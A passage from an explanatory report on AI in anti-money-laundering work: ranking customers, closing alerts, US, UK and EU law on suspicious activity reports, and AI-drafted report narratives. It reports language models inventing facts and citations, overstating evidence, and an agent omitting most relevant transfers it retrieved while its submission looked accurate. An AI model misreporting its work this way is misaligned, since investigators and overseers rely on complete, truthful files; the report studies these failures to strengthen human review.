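Three analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89 percent of the alerts they reviewed as mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's older rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out to about 269 confirmed mules instead of 129, or about twice as many from 43 percent more alerts.

The explanations contributed to this. Analysts first received charts of the features, which took them a long time to interpret, and they began to rely on the system only when it gave reasons in words. But Zhang and colleagues found that the language models sometimes overstated a feature's contribution, occasionally by a factor of ten. Since analysts read the explanations before deciding, the 89 percent may partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were.

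This is good evidence for using AI to rank customers. It does not show whether AI can safely close alerts, because a person decided every case that the system flagged. The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts could investigate about 100. The bank set the alert threshold at a score of 0.8, and about one in five known mules scored below it, too low to be flagged. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation covers only cases that somebody had reviewed and so leaves out mules whom nobody has suspected.

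The customer's age influenced the scores more than any other feature, and older people scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruiters. A bank that used such scores to close alerts would need to compare its missed cases by age group, since it might overlook young mules in particular.

Other banks have published less detail. Google Cloud's product page *Anti Money Laundering AI* says that HSBC measured nearly two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity and over 60 percent fewer false positives. These figures are impressive, but the seller chose them, and they do not include the share of suspicious activity that the system missed. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that the Norwegian bank DNB (not the Dutch central bank) tested a model that cut manual reviews by 51 percent and detected 80 percent of suspicious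 cases. The test dates from 2020, but it is more informative than most because it gives both the work saved and the cases found. In the example above, a detection rate of 80 percent would mean 80 missed cases instead of 20.

Bretton AI's customer stories show why both figures are necessary. In one, Meso reports that people now handle 95 percent fewer false positives. In another, Bretton AI reports that escalations from first-line review fell by about 95 percent at an unnamed financial technology firm. Assuming the number and kind of alerts stayed the same, this drop is harmless only if at most one in twenty of the old escalations was justified. If one in ten was justified, the firm now misses at least half of the cases it should investigate. The story presents the drop as a success but gives no rate of missed cases.

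It is also unclear how far such firms have removed people from the process. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin validated Bretton AI's agents, but The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* reports that the design the accountants praised includes "mandatory human review before final decisions". A bank that lets the same agents close alerts without human review could not rely on that validation.

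### Making a language model show its evidence

Torres and colleagues tested whether language models review alerts better if they have to cite evidence for their claims. Their system first collects a small set of numbered documents for the alert, including relevant transactions, the customer's details and the firm's policy. The model must recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, cite a document for each important claim, and list the evidence against its conclusion and anything missing. Software then checks that the cited documents exist and that amounts and dates match them. If not, the model has to try again.

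A further check tests whether the cited evidence influenced the decision. The software removes an important document, or changes a fact such as a recipient's risk level, and runs the model again. If the model still recommends escalating Northfield's alert after the nine unfamiliar recipients have been removed, its recommendation did not depend on them.

The table converts the results to a set of alerts of which 400 are reportable.

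| Method | Reportable alerts found | Alerts escalated to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 312 (78%) | 1,733 |
| Statistical model | 264 (66%) | 629 |
| Language model alone | 240 (60%) | 774 |
| Language model with evidence | 292 (73%) | 596 |
| Language model with evidence and further check | 300 (75%) | 566 |

The full system found nearly as many reportable alerts as the fixed rules did, while escalating a third as many alerts overall. Most of the improvement over the language model alone came from supplying the model with the evidence. Without it, 38 percent of the model's citations referred to documents that did not exist.

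The system missed a quarter of the reportable alerts, so it is much better suited to recommending outcomes than to closing alerts. The data were also synthetic. The main set contains 20,000 alerts modeled on the confidential records of the bank Spar Nord, and Torres and colleagues had to translate its labels into decisions to dismiss, monitor or escalate. Real customer files are messier, partly because criminals try to make their activity look ordinary.

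### Evidence that the agent found and left out

A citation check catches statements without evidence, but not evidence that the agent found and left out. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Bretton AI's, measures such omissions. It consists of 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and about five million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent starts with a few known transfers, searches for others and submits those it considers part of the case. This is closer to an investigator's work than to first-line review, but an agent that reviews alerts also has to choose what goes into the file.

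Using GPT-6 Astra, the agent retrieved an average of 85 percent of the relevant transfers per case. It kept only 69 percent of those, so its submissions contained about 60 percent of the relevant transfers. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only six transfers. Five of those were wrong, and the sixth was the clue it had started with.

Some omissions were reasonable. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers, but 192 of them had a value of zero. In another, it excluded payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it could not confirm the connection. A human investigator might have done the same, but would ideally have recorded the reason.

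The agent failed differently in the three largest cases. It retrieved less than 2.5 percent of the relevant transfers before it stopped, and submitted less than 2 percent, though at least 85 percent of what it submitted was correct. A reviewer who checked only the submission would have found it mostly accurate and had no sign that nearly all of the relevant transfers were missing.

The choice of model also affected what the agent kept. In the largest case, the theft from the exchange Bybit, GPT-6 Astra kept 52 percent of the relevant transfers it had retrieved. Three older OpenAI models kept less than 5 percent, although one of them had retrieved slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. A bank that changes its agent's model could therefore lose evidence even if the agent's searches stay the same.

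To detect such omissions, the firm should store everything the agent retrieved as well as the file it wrote. Software can then list the transactions the agent retrieved but did not mention, largest first, and the reviewer can ask why they are missing. Fu and colleagues also suggest that the agent keep a list of branches it has not explored. For an alert, the equivalent would be a note such as "did not check four of the nine recipients", which is a good reason not to close the alert automatically.

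### Activity that never raises an alert

Every method described so far starts with an alert, so none can find a customer whom the monitoring system never flags. Starling's staff similarly could not find the names its software left out. Regulators have penalized banks for gaps like these.

In a hypothetical firm, monitoring flags 60 percent of reportable activity, the AI escalates 95 percent of that, and investigators recognize 90 percent of what reaches them, so the firm reports about 51 percent. Improving the AI's rate from 95 to 99 percent raises the total to about 53 percent, while improving the monitoring rate from 60 to 70 percent raises it to about 60 percent. The monitoring rate is the hardest of the three to measure in practice.

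Firms can look for suspicious activity that their rules miss by reviewing activity just below the alert threshold, which the industry calls below-the-line testing. For example, if a rule flags more than five transfers under $3,000 within ten days, a customer who makes five gets no alert. To test the rule, the firm finds everyone who made four or five such transfers, draws a random sample and has people review them as if they had been flagged. Mixing these cases into the normal queue works best, because reviewers then won't expect them to be harmless. People should do the review even if AI normally handles the queue, or the test will repeat the AI's mistakes.

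If 2,000 customers fall just below the threshold and reviewers find six reportable cases in a sample of 200, the rate is 3 percent, which suggests about 60 reportable cases among the 2,000. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 130. In the earlier example, 4 percent of alerts were reportable, so customers just below the threshold would be almost as suspicious as those above it, and the firm should lower the threshold. If the sample contained no reportable cases, there would probably be fewer than 30 in the whole group, and the firm would have a reason to leave the threshold where it is.

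The same test works for a statistical score. For example, OCBC could regularly have analysts review some customers who score between 0.7 and 0.8. Zhang and colleagues explain that a lower threshold would catch more mules but also generate more alerts than the analysts could handle.

The best argument for letting AI close some alerts is that it can let a firm lower its alert thresholds. When people review every alert, a firm often sets its thresholds according to how many staff it has. If automatic closure frees most of those staff, they can review the alerts that lower thresholds add. Suppose that, in the earlier example, lower thresholds add another 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are reportable. The system would escalate 95 of those 100, many more than the 20 it wrongly closed among the original alerts. The firm would then catch more crime than before, but only if it used the freed staff this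 way instead of cutting them.

Below-the-line testing finds only activity that resembles what the rules already look for. A launderer who uses a completely different method may not come close to any threshold. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* proposes running a second detection system alongside the rules to correct their mistakes. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* also recommends audits of highly ranked activity, and relies on outside tips and information from other institutions to find cases its model misses.

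These outside sources are valuable because they do not depend on the firm's own monitoring. When the police ask about a customer, the firm should check whether the account ever raised an alert. If it did, someone can check who or what closed it. If not, the firm can run the customer's transactions through the current rules to see how far below the alert threshold they were.

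## Who decides that activity is suspicious

After an investigator finishes a case, the firm must decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. US law does not reserve that decision to people, so whether software can make it depends on what the law means by suspicion. The case for letting software decide to file a report is stronger than the case for letting it decide not to.

### The legal tests

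A national bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve money from crime, are designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer. The OCC explained in the Federal Register (2022) that national banks file under both its regulation and FinCEN's, which share these categories.

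Knowing and suspecting are states of mind, which software probably lacks. But whether a bank has *reason* to suspect depends on the facts it holds. Suppose Paul Reyes, an invented customer, deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,400 in cash on three consecutive days at three branches. The bank arguably has reason to suspect him even if no employee has looked at his account, and an alert listing the deposits is enough to show this. By the same logic, software cannot end the duty to report by closing the alert, because the deposits are still in the bank's records.

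The regulation adds a condition for transactions without an apparent purpose. The bank must report them if it still knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts it has, including the background. Much of what is odd about Northfield's transfers falls into this category, because an importer has no obvious reason to pay nine strangers.

A rule that counts transfers does not examine the facts, so its alert cannot meet this condition. An AI agent that reads the payment history, the customer file and the invoices arguably does, and the regulation does not require the examiner to be human. But the agent also has to judge whether an explanation is reasonable, and in Bretton AI's benchmark, errors of judgment caused most of the wrong decisions. The agent may also need an explanation that only the customer can give. No US regulator appears to have decided whether an agent's search counts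 as an examination, so a firm that relies on that search takes a legal risk it could avoid by having an investigator read the file.

### Interpretive Letter 1166

In February 2019, an unnamed national bank asked the OCC whether it could report structuring without a person investigating first. Structuring means splitting cash transactions to avoid the currency transaction report (CTR), a routine report that banks file on cash transactions above $10,000. The OCC agreed, with conditions, in its *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019).

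Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019) cites a 2018 industry survey in which structuring accounted for about 18 percent of SAR activity. If that share still held in fiscal 2025, about 500,000 of the 2.8 million reports that banks and other depository institutions filed that year would have involved structuring.

Under the bank's plan, a fixed scenario would raise an alert on Reyes's three deposits. Software would check whether anything excluded the case from automatic treatment. If not, it would fill in the form and use the bank's data to write a narrative covering the accounts, dates, branches, Reyes's employment and any note from a branch employee. It would also attach a file listing every reportable transaction. The bank would generally file within 30 days of the alert. The plan covered only US consumer customers whose alerts concerned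 structuring alone.

Several events would send the case to a person:

| When | What triggers a manual review |
|---|---|
| Before filing | An alert about anything other than structuring |
| Before filing | An earlier SAR on the customer |
| Before filing | Other high-risk activity close to the cash deposits, such as wires to or from certain countries |
| Within 90 days after filing | Any new alert, whatever its type |
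| Any time after filing | A law enforcement request for the data behind the report |

If the bank reported Reyes on March 20 and a new alert came by June 18, an investigator would review the original deposits together with the new activity. But an earlier alert that the bank had closed without a report would not exclude him from the filter. If the bank had wrongly closed several alerts on the same customer, the filter would treat that customer as having a clean history.

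The bank also planned to test a sample of the filed reports by hand, amend any that lacked information and use the results to improve the process. It proposed this for a trial period, but the OCC wrote that the bank's controls should include such testing. The sample contains only filed reports, so testing it can catch a narrative with too little detail but not a customer the system failed to report.

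The OCC reasoned that "reason to suspect" includes a duty of due diligence, so banks generally have to review transactions before deciding whether they are suspicious. The depth of the review can vary with risk and complexity. Several cash transactions close together and just under the limit may give an objective reason to suspect structuring, while a departure from the customer's usual activity might require a manual review first. The OCC also considered structuring less prone to automation errors than other kinds of laundering, because it involves simpler judgments.

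Structuring cases are not always simple, because structuring depends on the customer's purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 because that is what was in the till has done nothing wrong. The OCC addressed this only in a footnote, saying that a bank may rebut the suspicion through a manual investigation. In the automatic process nobody tries to rebut it, so the bank will report some people whom an investigator would have cleared.

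To satisfy the OCC, the bank must file every required report and comply with a separate regulation that requires a reasonably designed compliance program. It could violate the second regulation by failing to oversee and update the process. Failing to detect structuring or letting alerts build up could violate both regulations. The OCC refused to give the bank a "regulatory sandbox" that would have ruled out penalties and findings of violations.

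The OCC's approval covers filing without human involvement, but not software that decides against filing, since the plan sends every excluded case to an investigator. The OCC also did not assess anything like today's AI agents. It allowed that the bank might later automate other types of SAR, provided its controls kept pace, and said it would monitor such changes through ordinary supervision. A bank that lets an agent report complex cases automatically could therefore learn from its examiner, after the reports have been filed, that its controls were too weak.

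### The safe harbor and FinCEN's own rules

The OCC expressly left two matters to FinCEN. One is the safe harbor in the U.S. Code's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*, which protects an institution and its employees from liability to any person for disclosing a possible violation of law to the government. Reyes therefore could not normally sue the bank over a mistaken report.

The statute protects "any financial institution" that makes a disclosure and does not mention anyone's state of mind, which supports protecting automatic reports too. But in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the federal appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion that someone may have broken the law. The appeals court in New York rejected that requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). If no employee had seen the case, a bank sued in a court that followed *Lopez* would have to explain who held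 the suspicion. It could point to the staff who wrote the scenarios, but it would be safer to have an employee review the case before the report is filed.

It is also unclear whether automatic filing satisfies FinCEN's parallel regulation. The bank had separately asked FinCEN for a ruling or an exemption, but FinCEN does not appear to have published a ruling on the request. FinCEN's *Administrative Rulings* explains that FinCEN does not answer every request, and that others in a similar position may rely on the rulings it publishes. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) addresses how far institutions must monitor cash transactions for structuring, and predates the question of automatic filing.

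Since May 2022, a rule has allowed the OCC to exempt banks from its own SAR regulation, and the OCC named "automated or limited investigation processes" among the innovations it had in mind. But Orrick's *OCC issues final rule on authority for SAR requirements* (2022) notes that the rule does not itself create any exemption. A bank that obtained one would still have to comply with FinCEN's regulation.

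Congress has gone further than either agency. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires Treasury to set up streamlined processes, including automated ones, for filing "noncomplex" reports. Treasury must consider including reports of structuring and of certain transfers with little or no apparent economic purpose. The second group is surprising because the regulation requires an examination of the facts specifically for transfers without an apparent purpose.

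Treasury has been slow to act on this. In June 2025 it was exploring ways to streamline SARs, including changes to the form, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FinCEN* (2026) reports that FinCEN's director described similar work to Congress that September. FinCEN had also been considering "no-action letters" to tell banks in advance whether it intended to take enforcement action, but it withdrew that plan in April 2025. Its April 2026 proposal on compliance programs does not cover changes to SAR requirements, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program*. Banks that want to file automatically therefore still depend mainly on the OCC's 2019 letter.

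### The October 2025 answers

FinCEN came closest to taking a position in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, issued with four banking agencies on October 9, 2025. The answers apply to every institution with SAR duties, including money services businesses, and do not change the law.

The agencies say that cash transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The institution must also have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rules. A footnote adds that nothing in this answer should be read to conflict with Letter 1166 or with "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems". Without this footnote, the answer could seem to undercut automatic filing, which starts from such transactions.

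FinCEN's name is on that footnote, so a bank can reasonably take it as a sign that FinCEN does not object to the letter. But the footnote is not a ruling that automatic reports satisfy FinCEN's regulation, and it does not mention the safe harbor. A bank's scenarios should require more than a single deposit of $9,500, because three such deposits in three days at three branches are much better grounds for suspicion.

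The agencies also confirmed that firms need not conduct a separate review, "manual or otherwise", after filing a SAR. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that firms report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time this came to be treated as a duty to conduct such a review. Firms may now rely on their normal monitoring.

That saves work, but a person no longer does a scheduled second review of a customer who has switched to a method the system cannot detect. A bank that files under Letter 1166 should still keep the 90-day follow-up, because the OCC based its approval on that safeguard. The follow-up is consistent with the agencies' answer, since it starts only when a new alert appears.

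Institutions have no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had encouraged this but not required it. If they choose to document the decision, a short statement will usually be enough, with more detail for complex investigations. An OCC official told banks to update policies that still call for excessive documentation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators address ‘pain points’ in suspicious activity reporting* (2025). How much changes in practice depends on the examiners, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Release Updated SAR Guidance*, written when the agencies' examination manual still contained conflicting information.

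### Should an AI's decision not to file leave a record?

The agencies were thinking of investigators who spend hours justifying decisions not to report. There are reasons to extend the relief to AI. A language model can produce three pages of justification for every closed case, and a reviewer who has to read them will have less time for the transactions. The text may not describe how the model reached its answer. A firm may also worry that a file listing five warning signs and ending with "no report" will be used against it if the customer turns out to be a criminal.

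But the agencies' main argument was the burden on staff, and software can record its work with almost no extra effort. A record is also more necessary for software. An investigator can try to explain a decision a year later, but the firm may have replaced the model by then, and even the same model may give a different answer when run again.

AI errors also tend to repeat. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which closed 6,740 alerts, had been accepting "wages for temporary workers" as an explanation without checking for any employees. If the firm had stored the reason for each closure, it could search for the affected alerts. Otherwise it would have to review all 6,740 again, which would take about 2,250 hours at 20 minutes each.

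Firms have more reason to keep records when AI makes the decision, though the records don't need to include a long written account. The firm can store the transactions and documents the agent retrieved, the explanation it accepted, the version of the model and its instructions, and the outcome. A person who closes a case can write two sentences, as the agencies suggest.

### When software reports too much

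Defensive filing means reporting a customer to protect the firm, without any real suspicion. Financial Services Perspectives (2025) described the October answers as a response to expectations that had encouraged the practice. AI could lead to more defensive filing by making reports easier to produce.

Suppose again that a missed case costs an invented $50,000, and that a report costs $200 to prepare. A firm that cared only about money would file whenever the chance that the case was reportable exceeded 1 in 250. If AI cut the cost of a report to $2, that threshold would fall to 1 in 25,000, and the firm would file on almost any alert. The firm would save money, while government investigators would search through more reports about innocent people.

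Those people cannot correct the report, because the law forbids the bank to reveal it, and the safe harbor normally prevents them from suing. According to Morrison Foerster, the September 2026 joint statement allows a bank to tell a customer that an account restriction may relate to suspected fraud. That helps a customer whose account is restricted, but someone like Reyes may notice nothing. A bank could clear up an innocent case by asking him about the deposits before filing, but an automatic process skips that conversation.

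Banks may voluntarily report suspicious activity that they have no duty to report, for example because it is below the dollar threshold. In *Protecting Customer Financial Records* (2025), the OCC reminded banks to file voluntary SARs only when they identify "concrete suspicious activity", and not to use them as a pretext for giving customers' financial information to the government. It cited an executive order that criticized flagging customers, without specific evidence of a crime, over purchases at outdoor retailers or payments containing words such as "MAGA".

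The bulletin does not mention AI, but the limit matters for any system that files reports based on a score. If a model has learned that buyers of certain goods appear more often in past SARs, it may rate a new buyer as suspicious without any facts about that person's conduct. The bank should not send such a case to FinCEN as a voluntary report. To guard against this, the bank can require every automatic report to name the specific transactions and the suspected violation, and keep voluntary reports out of the automatic process.

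### When software reports too little

Someone at FinCEN may recognize a needless report as useless, but a wrong decision not to file stays inside the firm, as does a wrongly closed alert.

Penalties also fall mainly on failures to report. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for failures in its compliance program and its reporting of suspicious activity, the largest such penalty it has imposed on a broker-dealer. The firm must also review past transactions, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). The case suggests how large the penalties for missed reports can be, though neither account attributes the failures to AI.

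Firms already let software close alerts, and each closure is in effect a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. Automated closure is easier to defend for a first look at a routine alert than after an investigation has found warning signs, because by then the firm holds facts that an examiner could later call a reason to suspect. Once an investigation has found warning signs, a person should make any decision not to report, even if the firm files simple structuring reports automatically.

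### Britain's nominated officer and the EU's outsourcing ban

UK law gives the decision to an individual. Under regulation 21 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm must appoint a nominated officer to receive internal reports of suspicion. The officer must consider each report using the relevant information available to the firm, and decide whether it gives rise to knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or reasonable grounds for either.

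Under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the officer commits a crime if they receive such a report, have at least reasonable grounds for suspicion, and fail to tell the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that suspicion requires only a possibility that is "more than fanciful". An American BSA officer can also face personal penalties, but US law does not make one named person decide each report under threat of prosecution.

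A British reporting officer can use AI to collect and summarize the evidence, but an officer who signs whatever the system recommends could be convicted for overlooking grounds for suspicion that were in the file. The officer's personal duty depends on receiving a report. If software closes an alert before any employee sees it, there may be nobody to prosecute, although the firm would still be accountable for its controls.

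A British case also shows why it helps to have a person who can explain the suspicion. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million in losses after the bank delayed his payments and reported him. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank could be made to prove that it had really suspected him. HSBC won at trial in 2012 after its nominated officer gave evidence. It would have had a much harder case if its only evidence had been a risk score. Parliament has since protected good-faith reports from civil claims.

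Article 18 of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, limits what firms may outsource. A firm must report suspicions to the national authorities itself or through another regulated firm in the same group and member state. It must also keep several other decisions in-house, including what risk profile to give a customer, whether to accept the customer, and which criteria to approve for detecting suspicious activity.

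This ban applies to outsourcing rather than automation. A European bank could not hire a company whose AI agents reported suspicions on its behalf. Article 18 would not obviously prevent the bank from running the same agents itself, and the human intervention requirement in Article 76(5) does not list suspicion reports. But the regulation makes the bank's compliance officer responsible for reporting, so fully automatic filing would still be hard to defend.

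The rule on detection criteria may cause more trouble in practice. AI suppliers often update a model for all their customers at once. If an update changes which transactions the system treats as suspicious, the bank has to approve the new criteria. It can do so only if the supplier explains the change and allows time to test it.

### When the AI says file and the investigator disagrees

Ellen Park, another invented customer, runs a garden center and deposits between $9,300 and $9,800 in cash every Monday for five weeks. An AI agent finds the pattern and recommends filing a report on structuring. The investigator thinks the bank should not file one.

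Suppose the investigator calls Park and learns that her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. Park sends the policy, and her sales records match the deposits. These facts, which the agent lacked, give a reason for the deposits other than avoiding a CTR. The OCC's footnote allows this kind of rebuttal, so the bank has no duty to report her, and it should not file a voluntary report just to be safe.

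If the investigator has learned nothing new but finds the deposits normal for a garden center, it is less clear whether the bank must file a report. The agent's recommendation is an opinion about the deposits and does not by itself require the bank to file. But if the facts give reason for suspicion, the investigator's opinion does not remove it. The BSA officer should decide, preferably looking at the deposits before reading either recommendation. Calling the customer is often the simplest way to settle the matter.

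The investigator may also have found that the agent made a factual mistake, such as combining the deposits of two women named Ellen Park. The bank can then drop the case, but it needs to check whether the agent has mixed up other customers.

Some firms may prefer a rule that staff can overrule the AI agent when it advises against filing but never when it advises filing. This reduces missed reports, but it makes the agent's decision final whenever it recommends filing, even in complex cases well beyond what the OCC approved, and it builds defensive filing into the process. A better rule requires a second person to approve any decision to overrule the agent in a serious case, whether the agent advised for or against filing.

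If the agent instead advised closing a case that the investigator found suspicious, the bank would have much less room to decline to report it. An investigator's suspicion after examining the facts is strong evidence that the bank has reason to suspect the customer.

The disagreement does not pause the 30-day period. If the agent assembled the facts about Park on April 6, the bank should assume the period began then and settle the matter by May 6.

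## Drafting the report with generative AI

Once the transmitter decides to report Northfield, it has to explain its suspicion to an investigator who has never heard of the company. A language model can write that explanation in seconds, but this saves little time if someone has to check every sentence against the file.

### What the narrative is for

A suspicious activity report has separate fields for names, dates, amounts and the type of activity, and the narrative is its only free-text section. The FFIEC manual calls the narrative "critical" because the care taken in writing it may determine whether law enforcement understands what happened and why it may be a crime. The narrative should cover who, what, when, where, why and how, and use what the bank learned when it opened the account. According to the ABA Banking Journal, "why" means why the filer finds the activity suspicious. FinCEN's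 *Guidance on Preparing A Complete & Sufficient Suspicious Activity Report Narrative* recommends the same basic structure for banks, money services businesses and securities firms.

An IRS investigator may find the report two years later while searching for Marcus Webb. The report's fields show that Northfield sent about $41,000 abroad and that the transmitter suspected structuring. Only the narrative can describe how a furniture importer paid nine strangers and then produced two invoices with the same number. The investigator can use those details to decide which records to request and what to ask Cole.

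Many suspicious activity reports fall short. In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer who interviewed an IRS criminal investigator recalls filings that left out critical information and some that described activity too minor to report.

### Templates, summaries and arguments

Filling a template means inserting data into fixed sentences, such as "The customer sent [number] transfers totaling [amount]." This doesn't require a language model, and the figures come straight from the firm's records.

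Templates fail when a case does not fit their wording. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering in instant payments, tested on simulated data. The system explained some alerts by naming specific payments and others by naming only a general indicator, but it used the same template for both. As a result, drafts for the second kind said that the alert rested on "0 related payment(s)". Abolfadl fixed this with separate wording for those alerts.

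A language model that summarizes a case file leaves out some of the information in the payment records, call notes and news articles. It may omit an important fact or misstate one.

Composing an argument means explaining why the facts are suspicious and why the innocent explanations are not convincing. This is the firm's judgment, so it should come from the person who made it. A language model told to argue that Northfield is suspicious will usually produce an argument whether or not the facts support it.

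*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) notes that FinCEN gives no guidance on how a narrative should use a model's risk score, and proposes standard reason codes based on the features that raised the score. *SCAFDS* (2026) proposes a drafting system that may call a transaction suspicious only if it contributed enough to the score. Such statements are easy to trace, but a large contribution shows only that something influenced the model, not that it is suspicious. For example, the customer's age had the most influence in OCBC's system for finding money mules, but old age is not a reason to suspect someone.

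The compliance software company Hummingbird tested an early version of ChatGPT on made-up cases. In *Our Explorations with AI Narrative Generation*, Reiss reports that the model invented visits to bank branches and contacts with the police, even after the team told it not to add facts. The inventions almost disappeared when the team gave it a narrative from a similar case to imitate. But an ordinary template system saved about as much time and needed less checking. The model is now several generations old, and in *Using AI to Generate SAR Narratives*, Hummingbird engineer Zhang describes a system that the company has since completely rebuilt.

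Even a very accurate model leaves reviewers a lot to check, because they do not know which narratives contain errors. If each narrative contains 30 factual statements, and each statement has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, about 26 percent of narratives will contain at least one error.

### How Co-Investigator AI builds a draft

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting system in unusual detail. Naik and colleagues first gave case data directly to GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases reasonably well but invented events in complex ones, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. The team therefore divided the work among several AI agents.

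Software first organizes the transactions, account details and risk signals. A privacy filter then replaces names and other sensitive information before the data goes to an outside language model.

One tool scans the records for warning signs. Statistical models then use these signs and past data to estimate the probability of each type of crime. For Northfield, they might rank money mule activity first and human trafficking second.

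A planning agent uses this ranking to decide which of seven specialized agents to run. These cover transaction fraud, payment volume and speed, country risk, text in messages, location, account health and disputes. Another agent searches the news and sanctions lists. For Northfield, the planner would probably choose payment speed and country risk. But if the ranking is wrong, the planner may never run the agent that would have found the decisive fact.

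The drafting agent combines the findings into a narrative and sets out its reasoning step by step. The system also stores regulatory guidance and past narratives, which help keep reports consistent but could lead a draft to repeat an assumption from another customer's case.

Another agent then compares the draft's amounts, dates, places and identities with the original data, and uses a language model to judge whether the text is coherent. It also checks whether the draft left out any of the specialized agents' findings. These checks can catch a wrong total, but they are likely to miss an omitted fact that none of the specialized agents looked for.

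Finally, an investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the changes to improve later drafts. Naik and colleagues expect the investigator to rework the text, and they avoided an "approve-and-go" design.

### What the evaluation measured

Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts and the system's components from 1 to 5. The table's last column shows some of these ratings rescaled so that a 1 becomes 0.

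| Item | Average rating | Published as | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the narrative | 3.52 | 70% | 63% |
| Efficiency gains | 3.06 | 61% | 52% |
| Analysis of financial transactions | 3.50 | 70% | 63% |
| Detection of unusual locations | 5.00 | 100% | 100% |

Naik and colleagues conclude that the system saves investigators around 61 percent of their time, but this figure is the rating of 3.06 divided by five. The same method would turn the middle rating of 3 into a 60 percent saving and the lowest possible rating into a 20 percent saving. The investigators' view of the time savings was therefore close to neutral. The score of 100 percent for unusual locations is likewise a perfect rating and does not show that the system was perfectly accurate.

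Naik and colleagues do not say how many drafts the investigators rated or how much the ratings differed. They did not time the work, count false statements, ask police whether the reports were useful, or have the investigators rate human-written narratives for comparison. They did compare drafts with investigators' narratives in an automatic test, partly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but describe the scores only as consistently high. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of this and similar systems, recommends testing whether drafts are complete and faithful to the evidence, whether they help analysts, and whether analysts trust them too readily.

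Timing the work could give a less favorable result. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial of AI-drafted police reports, found that the software did not make officers faster. On quality, O'Donoghue (2025) quotes an executive at the payment network SWIFT who says regulators have applauded SARs written with language models. This is one person's impression, given at a webinar co-hosted by a compliance software company.

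### Evidence from 2026

No 2026 study appears to have measured the quality of AI-written SARs that firms filed. The closest evidence concerns the explanations that OCBC's system writes for the bank's analysts. Zhang and colleagues had three models explain 20 alerts. Evaluators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
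|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 |

OCBC chose the most accurate model, although it listed the fewest warning signs per case and Qwen's explanations were more complete. A firm that counts only false statements may therefore favor a model that omits relevant information. All 20 customers in the test were confirmed money mules, so the results do not show how the models would describe an innocent person.

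Giving the model evidence to cite reduces false statements. In tests by Torres and colleagues on synthetic alerts, requiring the model to cite documents cut the rate of numerical errors from 11 percent to 6 percent, and adding their further check cut it to 3 percent. Even then, the cited documents did not support about 12 percent of the sentences.

A second AI model used to check the draft may be too lenient. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) evaluates AI-written credit reports on five small and medium-sized companies. The automatic evaluator was less sensitive to invented statements than the human experts. Five companies are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is another reason to have people check a sample of what the second model approves.

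### Four errors in one draft

Suppose that the Northfield file shows fourteen transfers totaling $41,160 to nine people. Cole told the investigator that they were temporary workers, but the two invoices Cole sent had the same number. An AI system produces this draft:

> Between March 2 and March 10, Northfield Furnishings sent fourteen transfers totaling $44,160 to nine individuals and Delgado Trading. Its majority owner, Dana Cole, kept each transfer under $3,000 to hide payments to a smuggling network. Northfield has no known suppliers in the receiving country.

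It reads well and contains four serious errors.

| Error | Does a data check catch it? | What a person who knows the case adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong total: $44,160 instead of $41,160 | Yes | Nothing, if the payment records are complete |
| Invented counterparty: Delgado Trading | Yes | Whether the name belongs to another case |
| Unsupported motive: paying smugglers | Not reliably | What the firm actually suspects |
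| Omitted innocent explanation: temporary workers | Not by comparing figures and names | What Cole said and why the firm doubts it |

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a data check in which a language model extracts the values from a text and the system compares them with the source table. If they match, the system reports that the narrative is "100% faithful". For a SAR, that message would be misleading, because a draft can match every figure in the table and still leave out Cole's explanation.

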